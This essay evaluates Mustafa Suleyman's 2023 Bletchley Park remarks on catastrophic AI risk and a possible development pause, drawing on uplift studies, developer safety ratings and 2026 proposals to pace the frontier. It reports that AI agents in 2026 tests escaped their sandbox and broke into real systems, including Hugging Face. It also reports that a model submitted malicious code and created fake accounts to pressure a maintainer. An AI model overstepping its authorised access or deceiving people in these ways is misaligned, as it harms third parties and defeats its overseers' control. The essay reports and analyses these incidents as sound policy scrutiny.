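# Mustafa Suleyman's 2023 Bletchley Park forecasts on catastrophic AI risk and a pause in development

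## What did Suleyman say at Bletchley Park, and what would count as being right?

The AI Safety Summit of 1–2 November 2023 was the first international summit on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, hosted it at Bletchley Park, a former codebreaking base near London. Mustafa Suleyman attended as chief executive of Inflection AI, an American start-up. While there, he told reporters, in remarks published by the Guardian, that he saw no evidence that models on the scale of GPT-4 posed significant catastrophic harms. He also said that a pause in the development of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, might need serious consideration within about five years.

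Scoring these remarks requires defining a few terms. GPT-4 is the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, and a model "on the scale of" GPT-4 is one that took roughly as much computation to train, regardless of its ability. Catastrophic harm means mass casualties or the failure of critical systems. Existential harm means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. A pause temporarily stops the training of models above some level of size or ability, while a slowdown only reduces the pace.

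### The summit and the argument about pausing

Suleyman co-founded the AI research laboratory DeepMind in 2010, stayed on after Google bought it in 2014, and left Google in 2022 to start Inflection with LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the researcher Karén Simonyan. Inflection made Pi, a chatbot with a supportive manner. In September 2023, the interviewer Rob Wiblin said on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours that Inflection had raised more than a billion dollars and was building one of the world's largest supercomputers. Suleyman moved to Microsoft the year after the summit.

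That month Suleyman also published *The Coming Wave*, a book he wrote with Michael Bhaskar about keeping AI and synthetic biology under control. Its main idea is containment, which he explained in Marketplace's *It’s imperative* (2023) as the ability to slow or stop any technology at any point in its development. Someone who believes in containment has already accepted that a pause could be right in principle, so the open question was when it would be right.

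Others had already called for an immediate pause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories, including Elon Musk, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public, verifiable and observed by all the key developers, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not act quickly. The laboratories were to spend the time writing shared safety rules with outside experts.

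The laboratories did not pause. Six months later, in Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, the letter's organiser, Anthony Aguirre, called the coming British summit the best bet for "slowing down" AI, a smaller aim than the pause he had first sought. Hoffman told Axios that the people behind the letter were "virtue signaling" and had hurt their own cause. By the time Suleyman spoke at Bletchley, GPT-4 was already the threshold in the argument over a pause. His two remarks amount to a reply to the letter, that models of GPT-4's size did not call for a pause but that one might be needed later.

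The summit was cautious and did not aim for binding regulation. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of AI. Inflection joined OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in agreeing to give governments deeper access to their models for testing, according to *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* (Kinnard, 2023).

City AM's *Entrepreneur says ‘focus on the big guys’ at AI safety summit* reports Suleyman's other comments to journalists. He wanted regulators to start with the big companies because they had the resources and were building the largest models. He called open-source AI "a real conundrum" because it was good for research and small firms but could give anyone enormous influence. He was pleased that people were discussing which capabilities to regulate "over the next five to 10 years". His view that existing models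 were safe and any halt was some years off suited Inflection, where he was chief executive, very well. That is a reason for suspicion, though he was also inviting regulation of companies like his own.

The official record of the first day shows that the two remarks were ordinary in that setting. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) collects the chairs' summaries of eight roundtables, which Britain published as host, not as a statement of its own policy. Participants in Roundtable 1, on misuse, concluded that GPT-4 and its equivalents made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological or chemical weapons, which Suleyman could have accepted. But they also called the risks to the public significant and admitted that the study of these models and their dangers was at an early stage.

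Whether they disagreed with him depends on how much a slight advantage matters. Most novices who get a little closer to building a weapon still fail and do no harm. But if the weapon is destructive enough, one extra success among thousands of attempts is a catastrophe, so a small increase in probability is itself a significant harm. Neither the chairs' summary nor Suleyman's remark included figures that would settle the question.

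Roundtable 3, led by the Singaporean minister Josephine Teo, dealt with loss of control, and its conclusions were closer still to Suleyman's. Participants found current systems fairly easy to control, because the systems needed human prompts and generally failed at planning over time. They concluded that current models posed no existential risk, but they could not rule out such a risk from future ones. They therefore thought it might be suitable to take more substantive action in the near term, including greater restrictions on some aspects of frontier development or "potentially even a pause". Suleyman's five-year timetable was, if anything, longer than theirs. Participants in Roundtable 5, on what developers should do, recorded a continuing debate about how far, if at all, to scale capabilities.

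### What he had said in the months before

Suleyman's book tour left an unusually full record of his opinions that autumn, and his view of present harm hardly varied. He told Axios, in *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, that he saw no "real harm at this stage", since chatbots could say alarming things but could not do much. He would still rather act too early, and slow some innovation, than regulate too late. At The Economic Club of New York (2023) on 12 October, he said it was very hard to argue that GPT-4 had *caused* any significant harm. That is a weaker claim than the one he made at Bletchley three weeks later, because a model can be dangerous before it has harmed anyone.

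Suleyman also told 80,000 Hours that the models clearly lowered the barrier to making a dangerous compound or pathogen, because they could coach a person through technical trouble in the laboratory. He went further in late September, at a panel in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Series on Emerging Technology, U.S. Foreign Policy, and World Order*, where he said that without moderation such models added "enormous potential for catastrophic risk".

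He could say that and also find no evidence of catastrophic harm partly because he believed that developers could remove the dangerous knowledge from a model and that outsiders would struggle to put it back, though he was not completely sure of this. He also counted only the risk that a model adds to what a bad actor can already find on the open web. By that measure, he told 80,000 Hours, even Llama 2, whose weights Meta had released for anyone to download, had not materially increased the risk of catastrophe. This is a sensible standard, but it makes his reassurance depend on two empirical claims that few people had tested at the time.

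His public tone about existential harm varied much more. He had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI, according to *What do we know about Mustafa Suleyman's position on AI*, a compilation that a member of the Effective Altruism Forum posted in August 2023. A month after that post, he called talk of existential risk a "completely bonkers distraction" in an interview reported in *AI’s existential threat is a ‘completely bonkers distraction’* (Confino, 2023). Yet in the same interview he wanted limits on AI that improves itself, perhaps through licences like those for handling anthrax.

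When Wiblin pressed him on this reluctance, he said he had been talking about tactics, because policymakers stopped listening when they heard about superintelligence and paid attention when they heard about misuse. He also told Wiblin he put a "nontrivial percentage" on some kind of existential threat over the coming decade. His remarks to a group of reporters are therefore a poor guide to how worried he was.

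### Ten years or five?

Wiblin had also noticed a tension in Suleyman's dates. Suleyman thought that within two years an AI might turn $100,000 into $1 million by running an online business with only minor human oversight, but he did not expect to need a slowdown in AI capabilities for another ten years. If AI could run a business that well so soon, a slowdown might be needed much earlier.

Suleyman answered by distinguishing the risk that people use a model to do serious harm (misuse) from the risk that a model does serious harm by acting outside human control (autonomy). He considered misuse the problem of the next few years and stood by "a decade timeframe" for autonomy. He saw no evidence that AI was on course for runaway self-improvement, or that a model could cause mass harm through some property of its own.

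Suleyman said two capabilities could bring the date forward: models that set their own goals and act without oversight, and models that rewrite their own code and retrain themselves. He said Inflection was working on neither, and that he would step back from them when the time came. The March letter set its threshold at the power of GPT-4, whereas Suleyman's concern was particular abilities. He told Wiblin that even a training run a hundred times larger than GPT-4's would not be dangerous in itself.

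There is little evidence that Suleyman really changed his mind in the two months between his ten-year forecast and the "about five years" he gave at Bletchley. He had warned Wiblin that he did not mean exactly ten years as opposed to eight or twelve. He thought in short, medium and very distant periods, and used ten years to mean the medium one. He had also used a five-year horizon before Bletchley. At the Council on Foreign Relations in September, he called autonomy "the key question of the next five years". He also suggested that society should go a little slower over roughly that period and make developers show that their systems did no harm, an idea he described as "lightly held".

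The two figures also refer to different events. Suleyman estimated that a danger that would force developers to slow down might arrive in ten years, and that a pause might need considering in five. Governments act slowly, so anyone who expects a danger in ten years should want to discuss a pause well before then. The two estimates are therefore consistent, and it seems most likely that he had not revised his view. It is hard to exclude the possibility that he had become worried enough about misuse to want a pause sooner. In New York in October he dwelt on engineered pathogens and said that the available interventions "require action pretty soon", but he did not connect this with a halt in training.

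### Turning the remarks into claims

The remark about GPT-4 could mean only that, by November 2023, nobody had produced evidence of significant catastrophic harm from models of that size. One can check this against the experiments and incidents on record by then. But the claim could be true simply because few people had looked, and the participants in Roundtable 1 came close to conceding that few had.

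A bolder version is that models of this size were in fact safe, whatever anyone knew at the time. Later evidence counts here, including the record of real attacks. The most direct evidence comes from uplift studies, experiments that compare how well people do a dangerous task, or a safe stand-in for it, with and without an AI model. "Scale" refers to the amount of computation, not ability, so the claim also covers later models that are no larger than GPT-4 but much more capable. This version therefore becomes harder to defend as training methods improve.

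The remark can also be read as a forecast that frontier models would stay safe for some time. Reporters had some reason to read it that way, since Suleyman said that even considering a pause was years away, and his comment to Wiblin about much larger training runs supports the same reading. But the remark the Guardian reported covers only models up to GPT-4. If later, larger models turned out to be dangerous, that would count against his wider outlook but would not refute the remark itself.

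The pause forecast is easy to satisfy because almost anyone can "consider" a pause. If discussion is enough, Suleyman's five-year forecast was already true when he made it, and therefore uninformative. The March letter had started the discussion, and on 1 November the chair of Roundtable 3 raised a possible pause in an official document. A photograph published with the Associated Press report by Chan and Lawless (2023) shows Suleyman talking to a journalist at the summit that same day.

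The forecast about a pause becomes interesting if "serious consideration" means that people who could carry out a pause propose one, such as the head of a frontier company, a minister, or a legislator with a bill. Even this had a forerunner in 2023, in the form of a conditional halt that one company imposes on itself. Anthropic, a rival developer, had released its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and its chief executive presented the policy at the summit (*Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*). One of the people who devised such policies later explained in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a company would declare it unsafe to train a model with certain capabilities until it had certain protections in place.

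Suleyman's company had not gone even that far. In *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023), dated 30 October, Inflection promised to increase the size of its models in steps, check safety at each step, and not launch any model that failed its tests, but it did not promise to stop training. A fair test of his forecast should therefore require more than a company's private conditions. It should require that, before November 2028, someone with the power to bring about a halt proposes one that covers several developers on stated terms.

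On the strictest reading, the forecast is right only if a pause happens. Suleyman did not predict that one would, so the lack of a pause should not count against him, although a pause would settle the forecast in his favour.

"Might" is the harder word to deal with. If no government or company has come close to a pause by November 2028, a forecaster who had given it a 70 per cent chance would score badly, but Suleyman could reply that he only called it possible. He could also point out that he was talking about what might *need* consideration. Rivalry between companies, or between the United States and China, could stop anyone from considering a pause in exactly the conditions that called for one. He would then have been right about the danger, and wrong only if he had expected people to respond to it. To test the forecast, one has to read it as a stronger claim than his wording strictly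 supports, namely that by the end of the five years, people with power over frontier development would be seriously considering a halt.

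## Did the claim about GPT-4-scale models hold up?

When Suleyman spoke at Bletchley, hardly anyone had measured whether GPT-4 made dangerous people more capable of causing harm. Within three months, two teams had published uplift studies on biological weapons, the threat he had dwelt on that autumn. Both compared people who had a language model and the internet with people who had only the internet, the same standard Suleyman used to judge the models.

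### What the uplift studies measured

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4. The experts' version did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary one. Everyone answered questions on five stages of creating a biological threat, in sessions of up to five hours. Graders marked the answers out of ten without knowing who had used GPT-4.

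Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. For completeness, the gains were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. Neither group worked noticeably faster with GPT-4. None of the differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

That last result depended on OpenAI's statistical correction. Someone who runs twenty tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold should expect about one false alarm, so OpenAI applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With twenty tests, the threshold for each would be 0.25 per cent. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else. Critics seized on this, as Walsh (2024) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic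 Scientists. The correction reduces the risk of announcing an effect that does not exist, but missing a real effect is the worse mistake when that effect might be a pandemic, and OpenAI made the same point about its own statistics.

The other study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), came from RAND, an American research organisation. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan for one of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a language model. Experts in biology and security then scored the plans for feasibility on a nine-point scale.

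The teams with a model averaged 3.30 and the teams without one 3.52. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64 per cent of the time (p = 0.64). No team wrote a plan that the experts considered workable. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of summer 2023. They did not name the two models, so GPT-4 may not have been one of them.

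Twelve teams are too few to show that "no significant difference" means no difference. The published scores imply a 95 per cent confidence interval running from roughly 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better, so a model could have hindered attackers or helped them by most of a point. Who was on the team mattered more than whether it had a model. An extra team of people skilled at getting round a model's safeguards scored 5.24, the highest of all, apparently by reading the scientific literature carefully. OpenAI's study was larger, but the company admitted that even 100 participants could reveal only very large effects.

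One of RAND's two models refused so many questions that its users went back to searching the web, so part of the null result may reflect refusals rather than a lack of knowledge in the models. In OpenAI's study, the experts used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse, and they gained more than the students, though they also knew more biology and so may have asked better questions. If refusals explain the difference, Suleyman's reassurance applied to GPT-4 with its safeguards working, and applied less to a model of the same size whose weights anyone could download and alter.

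Neither team tested whether anyone could make anything in a laboratory, which is probably the harder part. OpenAI admitted that nobody knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous. Participants in the misuse roundtable at Bletchley had left the same question open when they called GPT-4's help slight. Both studies are compatible with what Suleyman said, but OpenAI's is weak evidence against the stronger claim that such models were in fact safe.

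### The record of actual harm

No one appears to have used a GPT-4-class model to carry out a mass-casualty attack or cause a critical system to fail. Walsh wrote in March 2024 that there were no reported cases of biological misuse involving AI. That statement is old, but people who have since argued that the danger is real have had no case to cite. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) based their argument on conversations with models and on the example of a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself to make explosives years before chatbots could have helped him.

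This clean record is good news, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because biological attacks are rare. Mouton and colleagues counted 36 among 209,706 terrorist attacks over fifty years, fewer than one a year, with a median death toll of zero. If language models had doubled that rate on the day of the summit, there would have been about two extra attacks by December 2026, probably small ones, and nobody could have distinguished the increase from chance.

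Brent and McKelvey, also writing for RAND, disagree with what their colleagues wrote in 2024. They questioned three models released that year, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and report that all three gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus. They think earlier assessments gave too much weight to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists supposedly cannot put into words. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, about twice the usual estimate for GPT-4, so their findings are directly relevant to models of the size Suleyman was discussing.

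They had no comparison group, however, so they showed that a model can give good instructions but not that a novice who follows them succeeds more often than a novice using a search engine. Their evidence makes it hard to keep claiming that models of this size are known to be safe, but it does not establish that the models are dangerous.

### When developers stopped ruling it out

In May 2025, eighteen months after the summit, a leading developer declined for the first time to give the kind of reassurance that Suleyman had given. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, including filters to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic had not established that the model needed these safeguards, but said it could not clearly rule out the danger, which it had done for every earlier model.

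OpenAI followed in July, treating ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. It, too, said it lacked definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm, and called the rating a precaution. The International AI Safety Report for 2026, from a series that governments commissioned at Bletchley, said that several companies had added safeguards in 2025 after tests failed to rule out that their models could help novices make weapons.

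A precautionary rating means that a company's tests could not rule out serious harm, not that they measured any. The companies also had a motive for issuing these ratings, since a model that might be dangerous sounds impressive. But the safeguards cost money and annoyed legitimate users, so the ratings were unlikely to be only advertising. The burden of proof had shifted since 2023, when Suleyman could say there was no evidence of significant catastrophic harm and expect this to reassure people. By the middle of 2025, two of the leading companies were taking precautions because they could not rule out such harm.

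The companies were rating newer and more capable systems, so their caution tells against Suleyman's wider outlook and not against the remark about GPT-4.

### Models that acted outside their limits

The most concrete damage so far has come from autonomy, although Suleyman had expected misuse to cause trouble first. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of an unreleased research model and of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly known one. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet, and switched off some safeguards to see what they could do. The agents escaped and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

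According to OpenAI, nobody intended this and the agents were still trying to solve the test. *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that they also reached four other public services. *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* (Cross, 2026) reported that there were at least 1,200 agents and that Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its systems. Those figures come from a small trade site and deserve some caution. Even if they are right, the damage was expensive and alarming but well short of mass casualties or the failure of a critical system.

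Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that month. It had asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm followed, but treats the incident as serious.

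In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed versions of the scenario to test whether the model could be excused because it thought it was in a simulation. The model often did reason that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar but less marked behaviour in other companies' models, so a fault peculiar to one model is not enough to explain it.

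Such episodes still seem to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems, after a faulty set-up connected them to the internet. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. That ratio is less reassuring than it sounds, because Anthropic was checking its own models, partly with Claude's help, and in most of those transcripts the model had no way to reach the internet.

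In every one of these incidents, people had told the models to hack something, and in most they had deliberately removed protections that ordinary users would have met. OpenAI says its production safeguards would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. The models stretched a goal that someone had given them, whereas Suleyman's warning sign in 2023 was a model that set its own goals. But he had also worried about systems that pick up arbitrary tools and make decisions without oversight, and the agents at OpenAI did both. In an interview that September, *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026), he cited the Hugging Face attack as a measure of how far models had come. He had expected autonomy to become a pressing problem in about ten years, but models were breaking into other companies' computers within three.

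### Was size the right measure?

In September 2023 Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that developers would be training models 1,000 times larger within three years, and that Inflection's own models would be 100 times larger than the then-current frontier within 18 months. If that had happened, a reassurance about models of GPT-4's size would soon have had little relevance, because frontier developers would all have been building much larger ones.

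OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute, but the research group Epoch AI estimates it at about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. Suleyman's figure of a thousand times that is 2.1 × 10^28. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That is less than five times GPT-4's estimated compute, so Suleyman's figure was too high for these models by a factor of more than 200.

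Other developers used more compute. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, or 24 times as many as GPT-4. Outsiders' estimates can be far off, and Kaplan says that those for Claude have typically been too high. Developers may also have done larger training runs without announcing them. Still, for Suleyman to be right, one of them would have had to use about 40 times the compute estimated for Grok 4.

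The forecast for Inflection was doubtful from the start. Future Timeline's *AI training models will be "1,000x larger in three years"* (2023) puts the company's supercomputer at 22,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip did about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a reasonable rate for training, the machine would have done about 4 × 10^26 operations in 18 months of non-stop running. That is about 20 times the compute used to train GPT-4, well short of the 100 times forecast. Suleyman left for Microsoft about six months into the period, so Inflection never had to attempt it.

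The thousandfold figure also fits poorly with what he said in the same interview about costs, as he thought a single training run costing $10 billion was at least five years away. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had put the cost of GPT-4 at more than $100 million, so a run a thousand times larger would have cost over $100 billion at the same prices. Suleyman estimated that each new generation of chips did two or three times as much work per dollar. Even two generations of threefold improvement would have left the cost above $11 billion. He seems to have been using size loosely, to mean that models would become vastly more powerful.

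Models did become much more capable, mostly by means other than size. Developers learned to get more from each operation through better data, designs and training methods. Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, a training run of GPT-4's size would match one 27 times larger that used GPT-4-era methods, and a run 24 times GPT-4's size would match one about 650 times larger than GPT-4's. On an assumption like this, Suleyman was wrong by a wide margin about size but roughly right about the capability he used size to represent.

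After the initial training on text, developers also made increasing use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. They also built reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that, starting in April 2024, the best score on its index of general ability rose almost twice as fast as before. These methods arrived at roughly the same time, which suggests but does not prove that they caused the speedup. Kaplan thinks better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent gains in ability.

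A finished model can become more useful without getting larger. OpenAI gave participants in its biological study a version of GPT-4 without web browsing or data analysis, and warned that such tools could make it considerably more helpful. A claim about models of GPT-4's size covers GPT-4 with or without those tools.

Suleyman was not alone in thinking about size. The letter calling for a pause had used GPT-4 as its threshold, and an executive order President Biden signed two days before the summit required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would have fallen below that limit. Suleyman also had less excuse than most, because he could see that smaller models were gaining the abilities of larger ones. He told 80,000 Hours that people were already getting the abilities of GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers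 inside it), from models with about two billion. He took this to show how cheaply people could run such models, and added that the total cost of training them had not fallen much.

By 2026 that qualification no longer held. A listener at Bletchley who trusted the reassurance and believed the forecast of thousandfold growth would have looked for danger in gigantic models. The models that worried their makers arrived much sooner than that listener would have guessed, and some may have been only a few times larger than GPT-4.

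## Has a pause been seriously considered within the five years?

For most of the three years after Bletchley, nobody with the power to halt frontier development was interested in doing so, though others called for it. In 2026 the heads of several leading companies began to argue publicly for slower progress. The two most prominent, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, both said they did not mean a stop.

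### From Bletchley to the summer of 2026

The governments that met at Bletchley soon lost interest in restraint. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, more companies presented safety frameworks, and researchers presented an interim version of the International AI Safety Report. France hosted the following summit in Paris in February 2025, renamed it the AI Action Summit and used it to promote investment. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended, recalled in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that organisations had to present their safety work in hotels around the city. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told delegates he had not come to talk about AI safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement.

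The next big demand for a halt came in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such a system could be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supported building it. This was a much stronger demand than the six-month pause sought in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, signed the statement, but no head of a leading AI company did.

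Anthropic had come closest to binding itself to a pause, through the conditional halts in its Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, reasoning that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the world could end up less safe. In November, the Center for AI Safety criticized this decision in a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". A promise to stop only if rivals stop too is weaker, but anyone who accepts Anthropic's reasoning has to look for a collective arrangement, and the company was soon seeking one.

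In early June, Anthropic called for developers to slow or suspend their work, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. In late July, Altman said companies might have to hold back voluntarily so that society could catch up. More than 1,000 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei, signed a petition asking the US government to help "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

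That government had just shown that it could act quickly. In June it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's, as the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) recounts in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. The intervention limited customers' access to finished models but did not stop the companies from training new ones. In August the government added a voluntary security review before release, with unclear terms.

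### September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast quantities of data. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence, though he had chosen Anthropic because he thought it the more cautious of the two. Herrera reported that Anthropic's head of alignment, Evan Hubinger, had also put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity above 10 per cent.

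Four days later Amodei published a plan to slow the whole industry, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents that was more capable but no better behaved could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

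These reasons are similar to the two developments that Suleyman had told 80,000 Hours might bring a slowdown forward: models that act without oversight and models that improve themselves. They don't match exactly, because humans still supervised the research that AI was speeding up. But the head of a frontier company was now treating similar warning signs as grounds for action.

Amodei proposed three steps:

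- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders the kind of access that employees have. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and helps to assess how models are trained as well as how they turn out. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to this step at once.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
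- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, starting where everyone's interests coincide, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours, and Altman promised similar outside oversight at OpenAI. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed "deliberate pacing" as long as a handful of companies did not control it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta objected that each laboratory already had the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe speed. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips, thought market forces were enough and wanted no new laws.

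Huang profits from a fast race, so his view is unsurprising. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised a similar suspicion about Amodei, whose company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown tends to keep companies in their current order, which benefits the leader. That explanation works less well for Altman and Musk, whose companies were behind, though agreeing with someone on social media didn't commit them to anything.

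President Trump's answer mattered more, because two of the three steps needed his government. He called the doomsday scenarios exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" for them. He also warned that tighter safety rules could give China an edge, as Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* reported.

### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan is therefore a slowdown, not a pause. Developers would keep training models but take long enough over each one to make it safe and to let outsiders confirm that they have done so. Altman said progress would remain rapid but should be "slower than it otherwise could be".

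A pause is easier to check than a slowdown. An inspector who finds a large training run under way during a pause knows that someone has broken the agreement. To check a slowdown, the inspector must know how fast a company would otherwise have gone, which the company itself may not know.

Amodei also thought that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He compared studying them for this purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Suleyman had also thought 2023 was too early for a pause. Amodei argued that by 2026 researchers could learn a great deal from models about what goes wrong, and that an extra year or two of this research could greatly reduce the danger.

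This is a good argument for taking more time, but it gives developers little reason to keep building stronger models in the meantime. If researchers still have so much to learn from existing models, they could study them during a complete halt. Amodei's case against a halt therefore has to rest on the benefits people would forgo and the competitors who would not stop.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Amodei's plan is far too timid. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he repeats his comparison of AI development to driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He argues that Amodei would slow the car from 90 kilometres an hour to about 50 when he ought to stop it. The comparison is persuasive if nobody can tell how close the danger is. Amodei's confidence depends on evaluators recognising the danger in time, and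 in July they failed to foresee what OpenAI's agents would do.

### Is a pause feasible?

The most common objection to a pause is that China would carry on. Amodei takes this seriously and says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He answers that the United States is far enough ahead to give up some of its lead, and can protect that lead by restricting exports of advanced chips. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees and supports three bills in Congress that would tighten those restrictions.

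America's small lead over China makes a pause difficult. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a later issue of his newsletter, reports Amodei's view that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. The "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain would use up that whole lead, unless China slowed as well or chip controls widened the gap. China's co-operation is also harder to win while Washington is trying to deny it chips. China called the September proposals a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

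Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, had made the same objection earlier in 2026. She said a pause would leave AI to be "exploited by other nations to their advantage and our disadvantage". The campaign group PauseAI replied in *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI* that no serious advocate wanted Britain to stop alone. The group wanted an international agreement covering only the most powerful general systems, so that work on narrow tools such as medical diagnosis could continue. It expected Britain, as host of the Bletchley summit, to lead the effort.

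Kendall objected to a policy that PauseAI does not propose. But the group's reply does not show that the agreement it wants is achievable, and a British minister might reasonably doubt that it is after Paris. PauseAI has a stronger argument when it says that Britain could at least ask, because asking for a treaty would give no one an advantage.

Even if China agreed, each side would still need to know that the other was complying. One expert thought a slowdown might be harder to negotiate than the Cold War nuclear treaties, according to CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Satellites could photograph missile silos, but a data centre looks much the same from above whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's modest training runs suggests that counting computation would not be enough either.

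Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this problem inside a company. Suleyman told Herrera that laboratories had discussed the idea for years without settling who would count as neutral, what the evaluators would do or when they would start. Those questions seem answerable, since bank regulators have dealt with similar ones. It is much harder to imagine a Chinese laboratory letting an American team work in its offices, or the reverse, so evaluators are a better answer to distrust between companies than between governments.

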